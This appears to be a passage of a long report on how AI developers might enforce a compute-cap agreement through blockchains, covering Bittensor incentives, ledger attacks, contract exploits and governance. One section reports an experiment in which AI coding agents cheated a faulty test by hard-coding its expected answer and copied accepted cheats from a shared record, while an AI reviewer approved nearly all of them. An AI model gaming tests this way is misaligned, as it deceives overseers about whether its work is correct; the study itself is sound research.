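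4. It pays validators according to their stake and how they scored the miners who earned rewards. With the penalty for excessive scores at its maximum, Z's share of the validators' rewards eventually falls from 20% to about 5%.

Bittensor describes this procedure as resistant to attack when honest participants hold a majority of the stake. If Z held 60% of the stake, the highest score with enough support would be 0 for M and 1 for N. The ledger would then reduce X and Y's scores for M to 0, and N would receive all the miners' rewards.

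That makes the distribution of stake very important. *Bittensor Protocol* (Lui and Sun, 2025) examines all 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. Miners' rewards correlated more strongly with their stake (0.5 to 0.8) than with their performance (0.1 to 0.3). Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Bittensor changed how it values subnets just after the study period, so these figures may no longer hold.

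### Validators who copy each other

Validators, like UMA's voters, are rewarded for agreeing with the majority, so a validator can avoid the cost of scoring miners properly by copying published scores. Suppose Z is honest but its tests give slightly different results from X's and Y's, so it scores M at 0.7 and N at 0.3. Under the same rules, it earns about 18% of the validators' rewards. If it copied the published scores of 0.8 and 0.2, it would earn 20% without running any tests.

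Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that, in practice, many large copiers worked out the likely consensus from published scores and earned more per staked token than any honest validator. In the worst case, a few honest validators would do all the checking while the rest copied them, and the ledger would show many seemingly separate opinions that all came from the same few tests.

Bittensor's remedy resembles the hash commitments B could use for its training log. According to Bittensor's *Commit Reveal*, the ledger encrypts validators' scores and reveals them automatically after a set delay. In an earlier version, validators revealed their own scores, so they could see the others' before deciding whether to reveal theirs. The feature is off unless a subnet's owner turns it on.

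It also works only if miners' performance changes during the delay. If M is still four times as good as N when the old scores appear, a copier can still use them. The same would be true of inspectors who check the five developers. If B has passed every inspection so far, an inspector who copies last month's verdict will usually agree with the others until B cheats.

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), by Opentensor, the foundation behind Bittensor, tested the idea on past data from 30 subnets. It simulated a copier with 5% of the stake and delays of up to about 23 hours. On 20 subnets, a long enough delay pushed the copier's return below that of the median validator. But a copier that gave up could only lend its stake to an honest validator by accepting an 18% fee, so copying remained worthwhile until it earned at least 18% less than the median. The copier's return didn't fall that far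 on any subnet.

### When the checkers are AI agents

Validators that all rely on the same AI model aren't independent, even when their scores are hidden, because they may all miss the same harmful updates. Using different models may not be enough either, since the models Kota tested as arbitrators tended to make the same mistakes.

AI agents can also learn bad habits from a shared record. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions prohibited cheating, such as writing code that recognised the test and returned the answer it required. Agents could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the problem.

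When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model in teams with a shared record of everyone's work, which marked code as accepted if it passed the tests. Among agents who saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the record was corrected to show that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not yet marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 82% if it had.

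These agents were doing the work rather than checking it. The one AI reviewer that Vaid tested approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The experiment didn't cover a reviewer who can see that other reviewers have accepted a cheat. A Bittensor validator is in that position when scores are public, so that case would be useful to test.

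The results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Using several different models as validators might therefore keep one cheat from spreading to all of them. But choosing those models could be difficult. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

This finding points to a drawback of public ledgers. Everyone can see which contributions the system accepted, which is normally an advantage. But if one of them was a cheat, every agent that reads the ledger has a working example to follow, and nobody can delete it. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. A subnet could do this by keeping both the test material and the validators' scores secret until the round is over.

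### What a shared run can require

If the five developers trained one model together and wrote their terms into the software, it could enforce some of the terms automatically. Each of those terms would still leave a participant some freedom.

| What the system can require | What a participant could still do |
|---|---|
| Updates in a set format, by a deadline | Send a valid update that harms the model |
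| Updates below a set size | Push the model slightly in the same direction every round |
| Raw data stays with its owner | Train on false data, or try to reconstruct other people's data from their updates |
| Payment for measured improvement | Add a backdoor that the measurements don't detect |
| The shared run stops at 10²⁷ operations | Continue training a private copy |

The last row matters most for the cap, because in DiLoCo every participant has a complete copy of the model after each round. The shared system could refuse further updates once the run reached the limit, but B could continue training its copy in its own data centre. The others would then have to detect an undeclared run, just as if they had never trained together.

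The developers would have just as little control over what anyone used the model for. Covenant-72B's organisers didn't try to control this, and published the model under a licence that allows almost any use. A group that wanted to restrict use could try to ensure that no member ever had the whole model. In BlockTrain, the method Toth and Oprisa tested, the model consists of several blocks, and each participant needs only one to do its share of the training. They also ran a model over the internet with one block on each of three machines. If each of the five developers held a different block, any of them could stop the others from using the model by switching off its machine. But in one of the training tests, a coordinator put the blocks together to evaluate the result, and anyone in that role could keep a copy.

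## When the ledger or the contract code fails

Bittensor's rewards and the five developers' deposits are only as safe as the ledger that holds them. Attackers have rewritten the recent history of several ledgers, and thieves have emptied contracts by exploiting mistakes in their code. In December 2026, two AI companies announced that some of the cryptography protecting the internet is weaker than people thought.

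### What it costs to rewrite a ledger

On a ledger that uses proof of work, anyone with most of the computing power can replace recent entries. Suppose an oracle finds developer B guilty and the contract pays B's deposit to the other four. If B had most of the computing power, it could secretly build and then publish a longer chain that leaves out the verdict. Every computer following the rules would switch to B's chain, and the money would be back in the contract. An inspector could submit the verdict again, so B would have to keep its majority until the contract returned the deposits at the end of the agreement.

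Nakamoto worked out how much computing power such an attack needs. *Trust at Scale* (Budish, 2024) examines how much the attack costs and how much must be spent on a ledger to prevent it.

Honest computing power depends on pay. Let *R* be the reward for adding a block and *c* the cost of running one unit of computing power for as long as a block takes. People keep joining while there is a profit to be made, so the number of units, *N*, settles where

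*Nc* = *R*.

An attack must also cost more than it yields. An attacker who uses *A* times the honest computing power for *t* blocks spends *AtNc*. If the attack would bring in *V*, the ledger is secure only if

*AtNc* > *V*, and therefore *R* > *V*/(*At*).

The ledger has to pay this reward for every block, even if nobody ever attacks, because computing power supplied last month does nothing to stop an attack today. Budish compares this to protecting a bank with guards alone. An ordinary bank needs few guards because it can call the police and robbers risk prison. Without police or courts, it would need enough guards to fight off any gang at any moment.

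In the paper's main example, the attacker spends an hour making payments it will later reverse, and the recipients wait another hour before handing anything over. The cheapest attack then uses 1.43 times the honest computing power for about 14 blocks. That makes *At* equal to 20, so each block's reward must be at least 5% of *V*. At Bitcoin's 144 blocks a day, rewards must total at least 720% of *V* every day.

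At $833 million each, the five deposits total about $4.2 billion. B alone would be trying to save only its own deposit. But if all five had broken the cap and the contract was about to destroy their deposits, they would share a reason to attack.

| Attack on $4.2 billion | Reward needed per block | Reward needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lasts about two hours | $210 million | $11 trillion |
| Lasts about a week | $3.8 million | $201 billion |
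| Makes the attacker's equipment worthless | $84,000 | $4.4 billion |

The developers could force an attacker to sustain the attack for a week by holding the deposits until a week after the last possible verdict. Even so, $201 billion a year is far too much to pay to protect $4.2 billion.

In the years before mid-2024, Bitcoin paid an average of about $250,000 per block. If an attacker loses only its running costs, payments of that size deter two-hour attacks worth up to $5 million. If the attacker's equipment also becomes worthless, they deter attacks worth up to $12.5 billion. Whether $4.2 billion would be safe on such a ledger therefore depends almost entirely on whether an attack would make the equipment worthless.

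Bitcoin miners use chips that can only compute hashes, so an attack that destroyed confidence in Bitcoin would also destroy the value of the chips. Budish thinks this may explain why nobody has attacked it. But a collapse would also hurt every honest holder, and someone who had bet on a fall in the price could profit from causing one. The market for bets on Bitcoin's price is large, with about $24 billion in open futures contracts on crypto exchanges in April 2024.

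Running costs may not deter an attacker either, because it collects the rewards for the blocks on its own chain. Under ideal conditions, including an attacker as efficient as everyone else and a token that keeps its price, these rewards cover the whole cost of the attack. Budish considers these conditions unrealistic, but they suggest that even $11 trillion a year could be too little.

### Three attacks in a month

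Attackers rewrote Ethereum Classic, a smaller ledger that split from Ethereum in 2016, three times in August 2020, according to press reports collected by Budish. On 1 August, attackers replaced 3,700 blocks and took $5.6 million. Five days later, they replaced 4,200 blocks and took $1.7 million. The attack on 29 August replaced 7,000 blocks, or about a day of history, and the amount taken is unknown.

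Ethereum Classic's tokens were worth a total of $860 million just before the first attack and $760 million just before the last, and later peaked at $15.6 billion. A successful attack evidently doesn't always make a token's value collapse, so the threat of collapse is an unreliable defence for Bitcoin as well.

By mid-2024, nobody had carried out a majority attack on Bitcoin or on Ethereum itself. The largest reported theft through such an attack was $18.6 million, taken from Bitcoin Gold, a Bitcoin offshoot, in 2018. B's deposit would be worth about 45 times as much, so we can infer little from the record so far about how well a ledger would work for the five-developer agreement.

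### Deposits that a ledger can destroy

In 2022 Ethereum switched from proof of work to proof of stake, in which validators lock up tokens and get votes in proportion to the amount. These tokens work like the five developers' deposits, but with the great advantage that a breach takes place on the ledger itself, so nobody needs an oracle to report it.

Suppose 90 validators have equal deposits and a block needs 60 signatures. Two conflicting blocks need 120 signatures between them, so at least 30 validators must have signed both. Their signatures prove it, and the ledger can destroy their deposits without affecting anyone else's.

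*The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus* (Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2024) proves that a blockchain can confiscate an attacker's deposits and restore the ledger if the attacker controls less than two thirds of all deposits, honest validators stay online and messages arrive within a known time. For example, if an attacker controls 50 of 90 validators and loses 30, it has 20 left against 40 honest ones, who can agree on how to restore the ledger. An attacker with 60 would still have 30 after the same loss, as many as the honest side, and could block its own punishment.

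The other conditions matter too. If messages can take arbitrarily long, an attacker with a third of the deposits can send two groups of validators conflicting information and sell its tokens before the groups compare what they received.

If honest validators may go offline, an attacker with half of the deposits can keep a private version of the ledger, as though it had received no messages from the others, and publish it later. Anyone who joins after that sees two equally plausible versions and can't tell which half was lying. A rule that punished the attacker would also punish the honest half if the roles were reversed.

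Where the conditions hold, an attacker loses at least a third of all the validators' deposits, so protecting $4.2 billion requires deposits of at least $12.6 billion. If capital costs 5% a year, as in the earlier deposit calculation, that comes to about $630 million a year, compared with $11 trillion without destroyable deposits. The true requirement would be higher, because the same ledger protects other people's contracts and an attacker could target several at once.

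Validators that stop signing are harder to punish than those that sign twice, because they may have stopped innocently. An attacker with more than a third of the deposits can halt Ethereum by not signing. Budish calculates that the penalties would be 0.09% of the honest validators' deposits for a one-day halt, 4.68% for a week and about 20% for two weeks.

If B could keep a verdict off the ledger until the deposits were due back, it might not need to erase the verdict. The developers could guard against that by measuring the contract's deadlines in blocks, since no blocks are added while the ledger is stopped.

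These costs don't apply to a permissioned ledger run by the five members, because outsiders can't buy their way in, and Budish exempts such ledgers from the criticism. But if two of the members stalled or split the ledger, any punishment would have to come from outside it.

### The DAO

Faulty code has cost far more than attacks on consensus. Budish's list of large attacks on crypto businesses includes seven that exploited code flaws, with losses totalling about $2 billion.

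The most famous target was The DAO, an investment fund that opened on Ethereum on 30 April 2016. It had no managers. Investors exchanged ether, Ethereum's cryptocurrency, for tokens in the fund and voted on which projects to finance, and smart contracts handled the money. Within weeks, more than 11,000 people had put in over $150 million, and the fund held nearly 14% of all ether. Under its terms, the code was the agreement, and no plain-language description could add to or change it.

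Investors in The DAO could withdraw their ether. The contract sent the ether first and reduced the investor's balance afterwards. But a recipient on Ethereum can be another contract, which runs its own code when ether arrives. That code could request another withdrawal before The DAO had updated the balance, and The DAO would pay again. An investor with 100 ether could withdraw it 20 times and leave with 2,000.

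The DAO had plenty of warning about its security problems. A paper in May advised investors to hold off until the fund had dealt with them, and a blog post on 9 June discussed the type of bug that was later exploited. By 14 June developers had proposed fixes, but the members still had to approve them. On 17 June someone took 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million at the time and almost a third of the fund.

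The DAO's own rules kept the stolen ether in a separate account for 28 days, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about it.

Supporters of a reversal said the ether had been stolen, since no investor had meant to give money away like this. Because the ether hadn't been passed on, the users could take it back without undoing anyone else's payments. Many also feared what a hostile owner of so much ether could do to Ethereum.

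Opponents cited the terms and argued that if the code was the agreement, the attacker had done only what it allowed. Someone claiming to be the attacker made the same argument in an open letter and threatened to sue anyone who interfered. Opponents also asked who would qualify for the next rescue, and how Ethereum could refuse a government that demanded one.

Ether holders voted informally, with votes weighted by how much ether they held. About 87% of the votes favoured a reversal, but the voters held only around 5% of all ether. On 20 July most of the network adopted new software that moved The DAO's ether to a recovery contract, where investors could reclaim it.

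A minority kept running the old software, and their version of the ledger became Ethereum Classic, where the attacker kept the stolen ether. Ethereum Classic's users had stood by the rule that code is final, but they had much less computing power to defend their ledger, which made the 2020 attacks cheaper.

The investors got their money back because people overrode the contract, so The DAO is poor evidence that code can replace a trusted authority. The five developers also have little reason to expect similar help. Many of Ethereum's users had a stake in The DAO, whereas the developers would be asking strangers to rewrite a ledger for the benefit of a few AI companies.

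Smaller ledgers can be quicker to reverse a theft. In August 2026, someone manipulated a price to borrow money against nearly worthless tokens, and validators of the Cronos ledger discarded 11,000 blocks to undo the $74 million loss (Daodu, 2026, *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*). This also erased everyone else's entries from the two hours those blocks covered. According to White, in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*, the reversal was relatively easy because Cronos has few validators and the exchange Crypto.com controls many of them.

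### Poly Network

Poly Network's contracts let people move tokens between ledgers. In August 2021 someone exploited a flaw in the contracts and took about $610 million in tokens on three ledgers. The users of all three would have had to agree to an override to reverse this theft as Ethereum had reversed the earlier one.

Poly Network appealed to the thief instead, while the issuer of one token froze $33 million of the stolen assets. The thief claimed to have taken the money to expose the flaw, and returned the assets over the following 15 days. Poly Network began calling the thief "Mr. White Hat", a term for a well-meaning hacker, and offered a $500,000 reward and a job as chief security adviser.

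To recover their money, The DAO's investors depended on a majority of Ethereum's users, and Poly Network's customers depended on one anonymous person's change of heart or good intentions. Other victims may be in the same position. White reports in *Blockstream pauses Liquid Network after attackers claiming to be whitehats take 4,000* that in September 2026 attackers took nearly 4,000 bitcoin, worth about $320 million, from the Liquid Network and left a message claiming to be white hats.

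### AI systems that look for flaws

The five developers' contract could be much shorter than Poly Network's code, which would leave less room for mistakes. But it would hold almost seven times as much as the thief took, so it would need very careful checking.

AI systems can do part of this. The benchmark EVMBench uses 120 known flaws to test whether agents can find a flaw, repair it without breaking the rest of the program, and exploit it on a private copy of Ethereum. According to *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026), the main result of the original tests of eight models was that finding flaws limited the agents more than repairing them did.

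*AI Smart Contract Audit*, by Mansouri, describes a newer test, from November 2026. Mansouri works at Dedaub, a firm that sells contract audits. Dedaub gave AI agents the code from eight projects in which its own auditors had already found 61 serious flaws.

| Severity of flaw | Found by the auditors | Also found by at least one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 6 |
| High | 14 | 11 |
| Medium | 39 | 15 |

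On the six projects that used Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, the typical agent found 45% of the serious flaws, up from 23% in June. A single short instruction to Claude Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra worked better than the multi-step systems Dedaub had tested in June. Across all eight projects, the agents also found 16 serious flaws that the auditors had missed, though none was critical.

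The sample is small, and each agent ran only once. Dedaub's auditors had also worked without AI, so the test doesn't show how well people and agents would do together. Mansouri concludes that AI can't yet audit a contract on its own. Dedaub has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the results support it, since the agents together missed nearly half of the flaws.

The medium-severity flaws they missed tended to be in a project's own rules and accounting. The five-developer agreement has a flaw of this kind, because the penalties cancel out if all five developers break the cap. Correct code would still apply these penalties as written, and an agent would see the problem only if it understood what the agreement was for.

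Formal verification, which neither test measures, means proving that a program meets a written condition for every possible input. Anyone who had tried to prove that The DAO never paid investors more than their balances would have failed, and would probably have found the bug. But a proof covers only the conditions that somebody thought to write down. It is obvious to require that a contract never pays out more than it holds, but easy to forget to require that five guilty developers can't refund each other.

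A contract that has to last a year must withstand attacks that use AI models that don't exist when the developers sign it. An attacker needs only one flaw and can try again with every new model. If a friendly researcher finds the flaw first, the developers can replace the contract only if they have given someone the power to do so, and that person could misuse that power.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

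Even flawless code relies on signatures to establish who is giving it instructions. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods used to secure the internet. The flaws lie in the mathematics behind these methods, so they are as old as the methods themselves.

The companies say the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. They are also moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

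The US government has been less consistent about the danger. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

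The companies haven't named the affected methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings apply to the elliptic-curve signatures that Bitcoin owners use to authorise payments.

Keeping a signature-forging technique secret gives defenders time, but it is awkward for an agreement among AI developers, because one of them may be the first to know of it. If developer A could forge signatures, it could send the contract instructions in the others' names or sign a false training log as developer B. The others would have to trust A's assurance that it had restricted access to the technique.

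### What would happen to old records

If forging B's signature became possible in 2030, the roots that B signed in 2027 would be much weaker evidence. A rival could have forged them, and B could disown genuine ones by claiming they were forged. But if the developers had published a hash of their signed roots in a newspaper in 2027, an inspector would know that the signatures were older than the forgery technique.

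The damage from a broken hash function would depend on how it broke. If B learned to create two files with the same hash, but couldn't match an existing hash, it could prepare a true log and a false one, commit to both with a single hash, and decide later which to show. Commitments B made before then would still be sound.

It would be much worse if B could take any existing hash and make a new file that produces it. B could then replace an entry from 2027 with a more convenient one, and the inclusion proof, the root and the other developers' receipts would all still match.

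Full copies would limit the harm. Anyone who stores Bitcoin's whole ledger has the payments themselves and could spot an altered one even if its hash stayed the same. B wants to keep its log private, so its rivals hold only the roots and would have no original entries to compare with altered ones.

The developers can protect old records if they act while the old methods still work. B would hash its whole log again with a newer function, sign the result with a post-quantum signature and collect new receipts. Someone would also have to confirm that the old and new hashes covered the same log, or B could substitute a false log during the change. An inspector could check this by reading the log, or B could supply a zero-knowledge proof.

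Five companies could switch to a new type of signature fairly easily. On a public ledger, the users would first have to agree on new rules, and then each owner would have to move their tokens to an account that uses the new signature. Chips that sign attestations could be even harder to update, because if the signing method is built into the hardware, the manufacturer may have to replace the chip.

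## Who can change the rules or override them

Users of a public ledger can switch to safer signatures only if someone writes the new software and enough people run it. Anyone who can make that happen can usually change other rules too, including ones a contract depends on. Platforms give this power to several kinds of people.

| Who decides | What they can do | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Token holders | Vote on rules and spending, usually with one vote per token | They need a majority of the votes cast |
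| Delegates | Cast votes for holders who have lent them their voting power | Holders can take their votes back |
| Keyholders | Replace the software or change its settings | A set number of them must sign, such as two out of three |
| Emergency council | Pause or change the software immediately | It usually needs a large majority of its members |
| Validators | Refuse certain entries, or run different software | Enough other validators must do the same |

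Many platforms combine these. Arbitrum, a ledger built on top of Ethereum, lets token holders vote on ordinary changes and elect a council of 12. In an emergency, nine council members can change the software without waiting for a vote.

### Votes and turnout

A proposal in a token vote is often a piece of code. Holders vote for a few days, and if the proposal passes, a smart contract runs the code. Groups that govern themselves this way are called decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. The fund that lost its ether in 2016 was based on the same idea.

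Most token holders don't follow every proposal, so many lend their votes to a delegate. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) measured how delegated votes were distributed in 52 DAOs. On average, the largest delegate had 45% of them. In the median DAO, the top five had 88.7%, and two delegates voting together were enough for a majority. The figures don't show whether large delegates do vote together.

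Voting power is less concentrated on some well-known platforms. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) found that a majority would take 16 delegates at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, and 13 at Compound, which handles loans, but only one at ENS, a naming service for Ethereum accounts.

Turnout in token votes is often low. Compound's rules let a proposal pass with support from 4% of all tokens, as long as more votes are for it than against. In July 2024, its token holders narrowly approved putting about $24 million into a scheme run by a group of large holders. Holders of about 13% of all tokens voted, and holders of just under 7% voted in favour. The group dropped the plan after an outcry.

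### Two takeovers that followed the rules

Build Finance was a DAO that funded new ventures. In February 2022, after a failed first attempt, one member gathered enough of its tokens to pass a proposal giving that member the right to issue new ones. The member then sold the DAO's holdings, issued more than a billion new tokens, and made about 160 ether, worth $470,000. Other members asked for the money back and didn't get it.

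As with bribing UMA's voters, this kind of takeover is profitable when the votes cost less than the assets they control. Suppose a platform's voters could redirect the five developers' $4.2 billion in deposits, and holders of 10% of the tokens voted against the theft. An attacker would need slightly more than 10% to win, so all the tokens together would have to be worth at least $42 billion to make the attack unprofitable. Buying that many tokens would push up their price and make the attack more expensive, but the attacker could reduce the cost by reselling the tokens afterwards or by borrowing them instead.

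An attacker borrowed votes in Beanstalk, an Ethereum project that issued a token meant to stay at $1. Beanstalk gave votes to people who deposited cryptocurrency with it. An emergency rule let holders of two thirds of the votes put a proposal into effect immediately, as long as it was at least a day old.

1. On 16 April 2022, the attacker submitted a proposal whose code would hand over Beanstalk's assets.
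2. The next day, the attacker took out about $1 billion in flash loans. A flash loan needs no security because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction, or the ledger cancels the whole transaction.
3. The attacker deposited the borrowed money in Beanstalk and received more than two thirds of the votes.
4. The attacker used the emergency rule to pass the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loans.

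Steps 2 to 4 took a single transaction. The attacker kept just under $80 million, and Beanstalk's total losses were about $182 million.

Platforms commonly guard against this in two ways. They can count only the tokens each voter held before voting began, which excludes tokens borrowed for a few seconds. They can also delay a vote's effect so that people have time to read the code. When Beanstalk reopened, it replaced automatic execution with a group of keyholders, whom users had to trust to carry out the results of votes held off the ledger.

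Neither safeguard would necessarily have stopped the Build Finance takeover, because that attacker really owned the tokens. A delay would mainly have given the other members a chance to sell theirs.

### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

Votes matter less where a few people can change the software directly. Bittensor, whose rewards supported the Covenant-72B training run, has a master permission called sudo that allows changes to its software and settings. Any two of three keyholders, known as the Triumvirate, can use it together. Bittensor's documentation from around April 2026 described the keyholders as trusted developers appointed by the Opentensor Foundation, and acknowledged that this arrangement was centralised.

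On 9 April 2026, Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor's governance "decentralization theatre". He alleged that co-founder Jacob Steeves in effect controlled the Triumvirate and made changes whenever he liked, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Dare also accused Steeves of four actions against Covenant, and Steeves responded to these accusations the next day (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026).

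| Dare's charge | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| He suspended emissions (payments of new tokens) to Covenant's subnets | He had no power to do so. He had sold some of the subnets' tokens, which affected emissions as any sale would |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its chat channels | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting honest criticism, and later restored the ability |
| He withdrew support for its subnet infrastructure | He wasn't sure what this meant |
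| He timed large token sales to put pressure on the team | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams |

Steeves did not respond to the broader charge that he controlled the Triumvirate. Unchained reported that a new website, Tao Papers, had published what it said were internal documents and ledger evidence. The site claimed that 38 of Bittensor's 41 upgrades since 2023 had come from infrastructure Steeves controlled, and that the other keyholders had added their signatures within minutes. If true, this would suggest the extra signatures provided little independent review, although a lead developer might be expected to prepare most upgrades, and the keyholders could have discussed them privately beforehand.

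Bittensor's token, TAO, fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Dare's announcement, and later to about $262. Loss of trust may not explain the whole fall, since MEXC carried reports that Covenant itself had sold around 37,000 TAO, worth over $10 million.

### What the code can settle

Part of the argument was about Bittensor's market, in which each subnet has its own token and trading in that token affects how much new TAO the subnet attracts. A large holder can therefore reduce a subnet's income by selling its token. Steeves could have hurt Covenant this way even if he was right that he had no special privilege in this market.

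Any two keyholders could have changed the software to cut a subnet's income, so Steeves's power to do this depended on whether he could count on a second signature. The code shows how many signatures a change needs, but not who influences the people signing.

In May, Steeves announced that Bittensor would start blocking emissions to certain subnets on the 26th. That was less than seven weeks after he had said he couldn't suspend them. According to TAO Daily's *Bittensor Will Start Blocking Emissions on Bad-Actor Subnets Next Week*, the targets included subnets that had long destroyed all their miners' rewards and had no plan to start operating. Others had no working code and used their stake to pay themselves. *Bittensor Cleans House* reports that a weekly review later paused emissions to more than 50 subnets, which could apply for reinstatement.

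Bittensor's *set-subnet-emission-enabled* documents, with code, a switch that controls whether new TAO goes into the market for a subnet's token. When the switch is off, participants still earn the subnet's token, but the ledger no longer adds TAO to support its value. Only someone with sudo permission can use the switch. Subnet owners could also use it until a change that unconst (2026) proposed on 25 May in *Restrict sudo_set_subnet_emission_enabled to root origin*.

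This evidence shows that the keyholders can cut off part of a subnet's support without asking its owner or holding a vote, but it doesn't prove that anyone suspended Covenant's emissions in April. According to TAO Daily's *Why Tao Templar Believes Bittensor’s Governance Evolution Matters*, Bittensor commentator Travis Millott accepted the reasons for the blocks but worried that a temporary power might become permanent.

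A developer, ppolewicz, had already tried to share this power more widely. In February, *Emission suppression via root validator voting* proposed letting validators with more than half of the stake cut off a subnet, although the keyholders could still have overruled them. ppolewicz withdrew the proposal two weeks later because validators "won't vote due to liability".

### Bittensor's later changes

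Bittensor's older documentation described a Senate that served as a further check on the Triumvirate, since a majority of the Senate had to approve proposals. Bittensor's *Governance* reports that the developers have since removed the Senate's voting system and that there is no voting on the ledger today.

In May, Steeves said a new governance system would arrive that summer, before the Opentensor Foundation dissolved itself (TAO Daily, *Const Unveils Bittensor’s Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*). The system was still not running in early August, when Bittensor updated its *Governance Plan* (2026), and it isn't among the upgrades listed up to October in Bittensor's *Releases*.

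Under the plan, a change would go through the following steps.

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits it.
2. Two of the three Triumvirate members must approve it within seven days.
3. Up to 32 reviewers then have between one and two days to object. Half of the seats go to owners of leading subnets and half to accounts with large stakes.
4. The change takes effect unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it. If 75% vote in favour, it takes effect at the next block.

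With all 32 seats filled, 17 reviewers would have to object, possibly within a day, to stop a bad change. Silence would count in favour of the change. Two Triumvirate members could still block anything by voting against it. The plan would improve on the present system, since the keyholders could no longer act alone, but it would give ordinary token holders no direct vote.

One change that did go ahead lets people compete for ownership of individual subnets. *The V431 Upgrade* (Arbos, 2026) describes the July rules, under which people can lock up a subnet's tokens to build "conviction", a score that grows over time. If a subnet is more than a year old and its holders' total conviction passes a threshold, ownership goes to the account with the highest score. In August, Bittensor changed the test so that one account must reach 18% by itself.

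Someone who permanently locks a share *L* of the tokens for *t* days has a conviction of about

*L*(1 − e^(−*t*/43)).

To reach 18%, a challenger must lock about 28% of the tokens for 43 days or 21% for 86 days. Tokens borrowed for a single 12-second block would produce almost no conviction, so this rule would defeat a Beanstalk-style loan. It would not stop a patient buyer like the one who took over Build Finance, and it does not limit the Triumvirate. The existing owner has an advantage because tokens locked to the owner's account count in full immediately.

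### Services behind the tokens

People can also control a platform through the computers that do its work. Mafrur (2025), in *AI-Based Crypto Tokens*, reviewed leading projects that issue tokens for AI services. Of the ten projects in the main comparison, only Cortex ran its AI computation on the ledger itself. Many of the others resembled ordinary centralised AI services with token payments and votes added. Mafrur uses the phrase "illusion of decentralized AI" for projects that issue voting tokens while a small group of insiders still controls training, data storage or software updates.

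If one company owns all the servers that run a model, it can switch the model off even if token holders vote to keep it available. Running models outside the ledger doesn't necessarily give one company this control. Covenant-72B's participants trained it outside the ledger, on computers with many different owners.

A project's description doesn't always make clear who controls it. Even Mafrur's sceptical study describes Bittensor as a network where token holders make decisions collectively, which doesn't fit well with three appointed keyholders.

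### Freezing stolen money

Validators have another kind of power because they choose which entries to accept. In May 2025, a thief exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, the largest exchange on the ledger Sui, and took about $220 million. The thief moved around $60 million to Ethereum, but Sui's validators froze the rest by refusing any entry from the thief's accounts.

This worked because Sui needs validators with more than two thirds of the stake to approve an entry, so validators with just over a third can block one. Returning the money was harder because the ledger's rules required the thief's signature to move it. Sui held a vote, and about 91% of the stake supported a software change that moved $162 million without that signature. The money went to an account shared by Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security company.

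The Sui validators left other people's payments alone, unlike the Cronos validators, who erased two hours of everyone's entries. Most people would probably welcome the result of the Sui vote, but the vote also showed that the owner's signature protects money on a ledger only as long as the validators want it to.

This power could help or hurt the five developers. If a thief emptied their contract, validators might recover the deposits. But if an oracle found B guilty, validators could also freeze the payment to the other developers or return the $833 million to B. They might do so because B had bribed them, a government had ordered it, or they believed the verdict was wrong.

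### Correcting a mistake without releasing a party

Anyone with enough power to correct every mistake can also release B from its promise. The software can't distinguish a correction from a release, because in both cases authorised people change what the contract would otherwise do. If nobody has that power, a single coding error could destroy all five deposits.

Splitting the power among several keyholders helps, but has a trade-off. Suppose the developers choose five outsiders as keyholders. Each has a 10% chance of accepting a bribe to release B, and a 20% chance of being unavailable or unwilling when the contract needs an honest repair. If they act independently, the probabilities are as follows.

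| Signatures needed | Chance that B can buy its release | Chance that an honest repair fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Three signatures look like a reasonable compromise here. But if one person can persuade the others to sign, as Dare alleged of Steeves, the first column of results is far too optimistic. The developers also shouldn't hold all the keys themselves. If every signature were required, B could veto a repair that hurt it, and under any rule the five developers could agree to release each other from their commitments.

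Delaying rule changes is less useful to the developers than to most platforms. On an exchange or lending platform, a delay lets people withdraw their money before a bad change takes effect. The developers can't allow withdrawals, because a deposit doesn't bind a member who can take it back. They could use the time to object, but that would help only if somebody had the power to stop the change. A delay also holds up urgent repairs, and the Cetus thief needed very little time to move $60 million out of reach.

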